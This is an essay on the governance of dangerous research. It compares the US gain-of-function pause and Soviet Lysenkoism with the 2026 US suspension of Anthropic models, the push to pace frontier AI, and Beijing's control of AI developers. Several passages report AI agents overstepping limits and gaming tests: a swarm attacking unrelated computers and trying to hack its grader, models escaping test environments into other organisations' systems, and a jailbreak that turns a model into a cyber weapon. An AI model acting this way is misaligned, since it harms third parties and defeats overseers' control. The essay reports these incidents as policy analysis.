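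The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH director. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and over three years the NIH let ten of the projects resume, five on flu and five on MERS. It lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals to create or use potential pandemic germs.

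The pause did not bind researchers with other funding. Officials encouraged them to stop too, BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported, but could not force them to. The later reviews had the same gap. In 2022, Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID virus. The university said it had not needed the NIH's permission because it had paid for the experiments itself. It did need approval from the city's health commission, because Boston, like Cambridge, regulates such laboratories.

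Foreign laboratories are harder still to control. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. It required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one such virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH depended on EcoHealth to tell it what was happening in Wuhan. It could threaten to withhold money, but it could not have done even that if the Chinese government had paid for the experiments.

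President Trump tried again on May 5, 2025. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries where they considered oversight inadequate, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. A stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the Biden policy.

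On June 18 the NIH told institutions to review all their projects by the end of the month (Elliott 2025). *Nature* reported that summer that the agency had suspended dozens of studies. The 120 days ran out in early September without a new policy. An American president can evidently stop government-funded research about as abruptly as any autocrat, but deciding which experiments are too dangerous takes longer.

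The order also asked for a strategy to govern research done without federal money, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. More than ten years after the first pause, officials were still looking for a way to regulate private laboratories. The limited reach of funding restrictions matters even more for AI, because companies pay for nearly all frontier development themselves.

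### The end of Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds from about 50 countries to breed better crops. But Stalin's forced collectivization of farms had caused hunger by the early 1930s, and the government wanted quick results. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how geneticists promised new crop varieties within four or five years, while Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised them in two or three. Lysenko denied that genes existed and held that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings.

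The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. His colleagues went on teaching genetics and criticizing Lysenko until 1948. That April, Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the Party, also criticized Lysenko in a speech. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*.

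Stalin edited Lysenko's main speech himself. Beside a claim that all science was based on class, he wrote, "Ha ha! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" (Baxter 2009, *We can always shoot them later*, a review of a book by the historian Ethan Pollock). So Stalin could spot some of Lysenko's nonsense, but he also believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, and no independent body could tell him he was wrong.

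Lysenko gave the speech at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that opened on July 31, 1948. Of the 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and eventually all did except Joseph Rapoport, whom the Party expelled.

The Party began replacing the heads of universities and institutes two days after the meeting ended. On August 23 the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. The Academy of Sciences, a separate body that ran the leading research institutes, shut genetics laboratories and rebuilt its research plans and editorial boards, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science*. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost their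 experimental mutant strains.

That fall, 127 university teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an official historian's estimate that several thousand people eventually lost their positions or were demoted. The state employed almost every scientist and controlled every journal, so a geneticist who refused to recant had no company or private university to move to.

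Some people still got around the ban. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetics to breed a high-yield, disease-resistant wheat, but he told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's approach. Other leading breeders also kept using Vavilov's methods under Lysenko's label. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who was president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko and was allowed to manage the Academy's purge, which kept its losses smaller than those in the universities. If a developer gave forbidden AI work a harmless name, inspectors who cannot tell one kind of research from another would have similar trouble.

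The harm to Soviet farming is hard to separate from the harm done by drought and collectivization. Lysenko promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest, but never produced it. The harm to biology is clearer, since no new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963, ten years after the structure of DNA became known.

In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear weapons program, asked the Party leadership to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but kept the support of Nikita Khrushchev, who had succeeded Stalin. From 1956 some geneticists worked in laboratories inside physics institutes, so *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* slightly overstates the halt when it says that all genetic research stopped until the mid-1960s. Normal teaching of genetics resumed only after Khrushchev's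 colleagues removed him in October 1964. Even then, the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting led the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

### The attack on physics that never came

Lysenko's victory encouraged physicists at Moscow University, who resented their more powerful colleagues in the Academy of Sciences. In late 1948, according to Kojevnikov's *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), the ministry of higher education proposed a national conference on "idealism" in physics, meaning ideas that supposedly denied that the material world came first. Critics found such ideas in quantum mechanics and relativity. Sergei Vavilov signed the proposal too, apparently so that the Academy would have a say.

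The conference's organizing committee met 41 times in three months. It collected accusations, mainly against prominent academicians, most of them Jewish, and told two physicists to prepare public confessions. It expected 600 people to attend on March 21, 1949, but the conference never took place.

The best-known explanation for the cancellation of the conference comes from the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. In his account, Stalin calls it off and tells Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the bomb project, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." In the version physicists used to tell, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had warned Beria that the conference would disrupt work on the bomb. Vizgin (1999) also argues, in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, that the bomb saved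 physics from the fate of biology.

Kojevnikov found no documents that support the story. The Party's secretariat made the decision, and he saw no evidence that Stalin or Beria took part. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb and lacked the standing to make such a demand. Instead, a propaganda official suggested postponing the meeting, without proposing a new date, because the preparations had been poor. The secretariat agreed on April 9, probably without much discussion. Baxter writes that the records Pollock studied give no explicit reason, but thinks the bomb is the obvious one.

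In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway doubts a famous story that Beria listed how each scientist would be punished if the first bomb failed. He gives more weight to a story he heard from Yulii Khariton, who led the weapons laboratory. When Party investigators criticized a physicist there for defending genetics, Beria asked Khariton whether he needed the man. Khariton said yes, and the physicist stayed.

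Even if Stalin never made the remark, Kojevnikov's own research shows that the accusers avoided people who worked on the bomb. But he also thinks the conference would have changed who held the top jobs in physics without banning any theory. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, also warns against exaggerating the role of ideology in what was partly a quarrel over wartime grievances. So physics was probably in less danger than genetics had been, and academic politics, as well as the bomb, helps explain why the two fields fared differently.

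### Reach, error and military exemptions

The Soviet government moved much faster than the American one once its leader had decided. It began purging geneticists within days, while the American funding pause came almost three years after news of the ferret experiments. The Soviet halt also reached further, into classrooms and seed stations across the country and, through Soviet influence, into much of Eastern Europe. But it did not slow genetics in the West. James Watson, an American who later signed Berg's letter, was one of the two men who worked out the structure of DNA. A country that halted AI research on its own would also risk seeing the research continue elsewhere.

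The American halts were easier to correct than the Soviet one. Berg's letter asked for a delay only until scientists could assess the risks, and the 2014 pause included a formal review of risks and benefits. Scientists who thought the rules were too strict could say so and keep their jobs. Soviet geneticists had a much stronger case against the halt in their field, but it lasted 16 years and ended only after a change of leader.

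Neither government would give up research it considered necessary for its security. The American pause exempted such research, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly began using the new genetics to develop biological weapons. In 1949 the Soviet Union had protected its nuclear physicists, who were doing the most dangerous research in the country.

Stalin's government had the power to stop a science, and it used that power against genetics, which was harmless, because of a false theory. His rule was more arbitrary than that of most dictators, so other centralized states would not necessarily choose as badly. Today the American and Chinese governments both see frontier AI as a source of military strength, which makes it more like Soviet physics than Soviet genetics.

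## The forced shutdown and voluntary slowdowns of American AI in 2026

In June 2026 the American government made a company withdraw two frontier AI models within hours. Over the following months, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for limits on how fast they could all develop such models, and the government turned them down. The government could therefore act quickly against frontier AI, at least in one narrow way, but did not want to slow its development.

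### The order of June 12

The two models belonged to Anthropic, a San Francisco company that presents itself as more cautious than its rivals. In April, Anthropic had shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software security flaws for wider release. In early June, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. When someone asked Fable 5 about hacking or biology, an older model answered. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for invited users (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

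Federal oversight of new models was voluntary at the time. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2 (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It let agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser.

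Ten days after the signing, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning.

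The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found one that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused.

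Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, a demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, but pointed out that the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

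Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous of the two models, but officials knew who would be using it. Fable 5 stayed off until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company began restoring access the next day, July 1.

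On the day of the partial return, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It did so because the administration had asked it to, without waiting for a letter of its own. Naoto Kan's request to close the Hamaoka reactors worked in much the same way.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which regulate the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to apply for a license, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. They had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But they had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

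An export in this sense doesn't have to cross a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the same building, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The model's weights would probably count as controlled technology, but people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers to their questions, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

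Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call access to Fable a release of the model. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. The essay also notes that the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country.

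The government had two possible replies. One is that people can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The other, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

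In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but the order ended a week later, so the court had little time to rule on it.

### A fast decision without a process

The June order suggests that a democracy can act quickly on AI. There was no vote or prior court review, and a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was offline by midnight. That was slightly less warning than China's regulators gave Ant's investors. American law already gives the president's officials nearly unchecked power over trade and national security, and enforcement took almost no administrative effort because a single company ran both models on servers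 it controlled. The government could not have recalled the models if people had been able to download the weights.

The same features made the order look arbitrary. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the government created a licensing system without tests or published thresholds, and applied it after customers already depended on the model. Anthropic also had reason to suspect a grudge. In March the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

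The government never published its evidence, so it is hard to say which motive mattered more. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, but a published standard would have made it possible to tell. RWE could at least get a court to rule that Hesse had closed its reactors illegally, a remedy Ant's investors did not have. Anthropic was somewhere in between. It could have sued, but it chose to obey and negotiate, which was probably the fastest way to get its customers back.

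Both sides agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block releases, with outside assessments and safeguards against political favoritism. Anthropic repeated in its statement that this power needed a transparent process set out in law.

The order did very little to slow frontier AI. It stopped people from using two finished models, but Anthropic could still train new ones, and its American researchers could apparently keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their work. The ban on foreign staff may have disrupted research, but Rozenshtein thought it might also sideline the people needed to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. That would have reduced the companies'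 income and eventually their spending on research, but they could still have built more capable models for their own use.

The legal theory wouldn't extend easily to training either. When American engineers train a model in an American data center and don't show it to any foreigners, nothing is exported. The government would need a different law to stop them.

### The campaign for a slower pace

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter calling on the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors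 and of being naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The critics also asked why companies needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

On September 12 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A swarm of these agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

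Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

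Politicians in Washington were much less enthusiastic. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should not rush into "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he also argued China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI.

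Johnson's worry has some basis in Amodei's own numbers. Amodei thought that gaining even a year or two by slowing down would greatly reduce the risk, but he put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A slowdown of the length he wanted would therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed too, and Beijing had dismissed the idea. A slowdown of a few months would fit within the lead, and Johnson's argument doesn't rule it out.

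Sacks attacked the companies' motives. Two days after the essay, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative website. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that later that week he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the debate, was "orchestrated."

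Sacks was right that any of the companies could slow down alone, but one that did would lose ground to the others, much as a Chinese carmaker would if it alone stopped cutting prices. The companies were asking for protection from one another, which only the government could provide. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

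### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump met AI industry heads at the White House, and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement offered by the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" and ordered federal agencies the same day to use it in place of "artificial intelligence."

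*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

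These are sensible ways to catch a dangerous model, but none of them limits how fast a company may build the next one. The accord also created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Johnson told reporters that the meeting would be remembered as one of the most historic ever held (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

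The executives' warnings gained them little support, and by late October lawmakers and White House officials had come to regard AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). The companies tried again on November 30. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, each company would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

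Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was the most specific. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, training or internal use through a defined process that would prevent secretive decisions like the one in June. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop others. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

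Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford to follow and start-ups couldn't. His main example was the many small custom models that businesses use, but Amodei's proposals are for companies at the frontier, where training a model already costs far more than hiring auditors and evaluators.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law, as VandeHei and Allen point out. This could change soon, because the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Democrats are among those calling for new restrictions. An election helped make Germany's reactor moratorium permanent, but the Greens had campaigned for decades, and the pacing debate is only a few months old.

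### Anthropic's delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the frontier to alignment and related work.

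Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length may be a substantial competitive setback for Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Using a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development, the group produced a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though it thought this was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

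Two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The share is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its engineers can use the time to improve their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Barnett's plan includes limits on research for this reason. The share is also small because rival companies kept training.

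Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect than a six-week delay because it would apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

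*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone AI far surpassing humans by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, and all these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI contributes to research. Even so, 126 days is about a third of the year that Amodei gave as his minimum.

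Some critics found the offer insulting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving toward a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was more sympathetic to the proposed law but thought Anthropic's safety standards were still far too low.

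Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that the delay is real, and a rival government would have even less evidence than a suspicious American. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant deception. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm whether the pause is real if the company let them publish what they saw.

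### How outsiders learn about AI incidents

The public knows a fair amount about what has gone wrong in American AI, largely because the companies disclosed it. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in late August, whereas the Soviet Union took five years to publish a comparably independent account of Chernobyl. Amodei drew on METR's investigation for his September essay.

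On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the concerns. These concerns resemble the warning that Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass on before the Three Mile Island accident, except that journalists learned of them before anyone suffered serious harm.

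In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had breached its trust by mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press. One of them said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but the case may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three could still make their accusations in public, whereas the police made Li Wenliang sign a confession.

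State laws reduce the need to rely on a company's goodwill or an employee's courage. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Trump has tried to limit such laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists an order he signed in December 2025 to protect companies from the cost of complying with different rules in every state. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

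The European Union may impose the first serious penalties. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies had disclosed these incidents. If regulators investigate only companies that come forward, the next company to have an incident may hide it, as a Chinese official might hide bad news. Reporting laws can counter this only if companies think hiding an incident is riskier than admitting it.

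## Beijing's control over Chinese frontier AI developers

American officials had to stretch an export law to take two Anthropic models offline. Chinese officials have more ways to pressure an AI developer, and courts are unlikely to question how those powers are used. Officials influence what chatbots tell people, which chips companies buy and where engineers may travel. But no public evidence suggests that they have ever stopped a training run because a model might be dangerous.

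### What Beijing can do to a developer

A company has to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment. The regulator's auditors mostly check how a model answers politically sensitive questions. The rules, which took effect in August 2023, exempt models that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public. A developer could therefore train a far more capable model and use it to speed up its own research without registering it.

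Officials also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese chips. The aim was to build up China's own chip industry, but the pressure may also have unintentionally delayed the training of a frontier model. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after the training kept failing.

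The government controls the people who work in AI even more tightly. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports because the government could treat what they know as state secrets. The Carnegie Endowment also describes reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told recruiters not to approach its staff. The government has advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. These measures are meant to keep talent and secrets in China, but they would also help enforce the limits on research in Barnett's plan.

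Beijing can also block the sale of an AI company that has moved its headquarters out of China. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in late 2025. The Chinese government barred Manus executives from leaving China while it investigated the deal, then blocked the sale on national security grounds (Wang, 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*).

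In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that companies have already made public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

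Only the guidance on chips and the restrictions on staff directly affect training. Registration covers public services, export controls cover what leaves the country, and blocking a deal changes who owns or finances a company. China has no general limit on training compute and does not license training runs. The leadership could probably halt training without such rules at first, because after what happened to Alibaba and Ant in 2021, the head of an AI company would be unlikely to refuse an order to stop. Officials would then have to check whether the company had obeyed.

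### How much computing power officials can see

Chinese officials can find a large data center in China fairly easily, but they know less about what happens inside. In 2025 the state planning agency had to survey the country's data centers after a building boom left many partly empty, Reuters reported.

Smuggled chips are a smaller problem for Beijing than for Washington, because the smugglers are evading American law and have less reason to hide from Chinese officials. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for about three dozen data centers, mostly in China's western deserts. The data centers' plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American law barred the companies from buying. Local officials had evidently seen plans for enough chips to train a frontier model, although Bloomberg could not determine how many of the chips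 had arrived.

If Beijing limited training, smugglers would gain a reason to hide chips from Chinese officials, and they already know how to move them without records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run at the bottom of Barnett's range, if one developer could collect them all.

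Rented data centers abroad are harder for Beijing to monitor. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data, according to The Wall Street Journal. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. That is roughly a quarter of the smallest cluster Barnett thinks a frontier run needs. By late 2025 two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training models in Southeast Asian data centers, the Financial Times reported.

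Chinese inspectors have no right to enter a building in Malaysia or read its electricity meter, but they could still question a developer's managers in China, follow its payments and examine its engineers' work. A big developer would struggle to hide a long training run from a government determined to find it, though a foreign subsidiary with its own staff and bank accounts would have a better chance.

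American policy could make it easier for Beijing to control Chinese developers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei, in his September essay, urged Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. If Washington succeeded, Chinese developers would have to do more of their training in China, where Beijing could monitor it.

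### When control tightens and loosens

Beijing may not always use these powers. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind or growth slows.

In 2017, when Beijing was trying to catch up with the United States, it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials subsidized AI companies and barely regulated them. China's share of global equity investment in AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. By 2020 many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up, partly because its companies dominated facial recognition. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and the government thought growth was strong enough for it to confront the internet platforms. It also wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, but some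 were too vague to enforce, such as one that told companies to "actively transmit positive energy."

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. China's economy grew by only about 3 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars publicly suggested changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the government softened the rules before issuing them in July. The state planning agency, which is responsible for growth, signed the final version directly after the internet regulator. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

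DeepSeek's R1 restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025, but the economy was still weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment did not predict whether the renewed confidence would lead to tighter control or the weak economy would keep it loose. The blocked Manus sale and the export proposal look like a return to tighter control, but rivalry with the United States could explain them equally well.

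This history covers only a few changes of direction, and confidence and growth moved together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. More seriously for anyone hoping for a slowdown, Beijing was tightening its control over information, data and company owners, and even at its strictest it did not limit how capable an AI model could become.

The pattern would also make a joint slowdown difficult, because the two countries cannot both be ahead. Beijing seems most willing to restrain its companies when it thinks they are doing well against foreign rivals, and many American politicians will consider a slowdown only if the United States keeps its lead.

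### What officials say about the danger

State security minister Chen Yixin's September essay is some of the best evidence that Beijing's fear for its own rule could lead to restraint. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen warned about political security and called for a platform to monitor AI risks and faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. A law on research could cover training runs that the present registration system does not cover.

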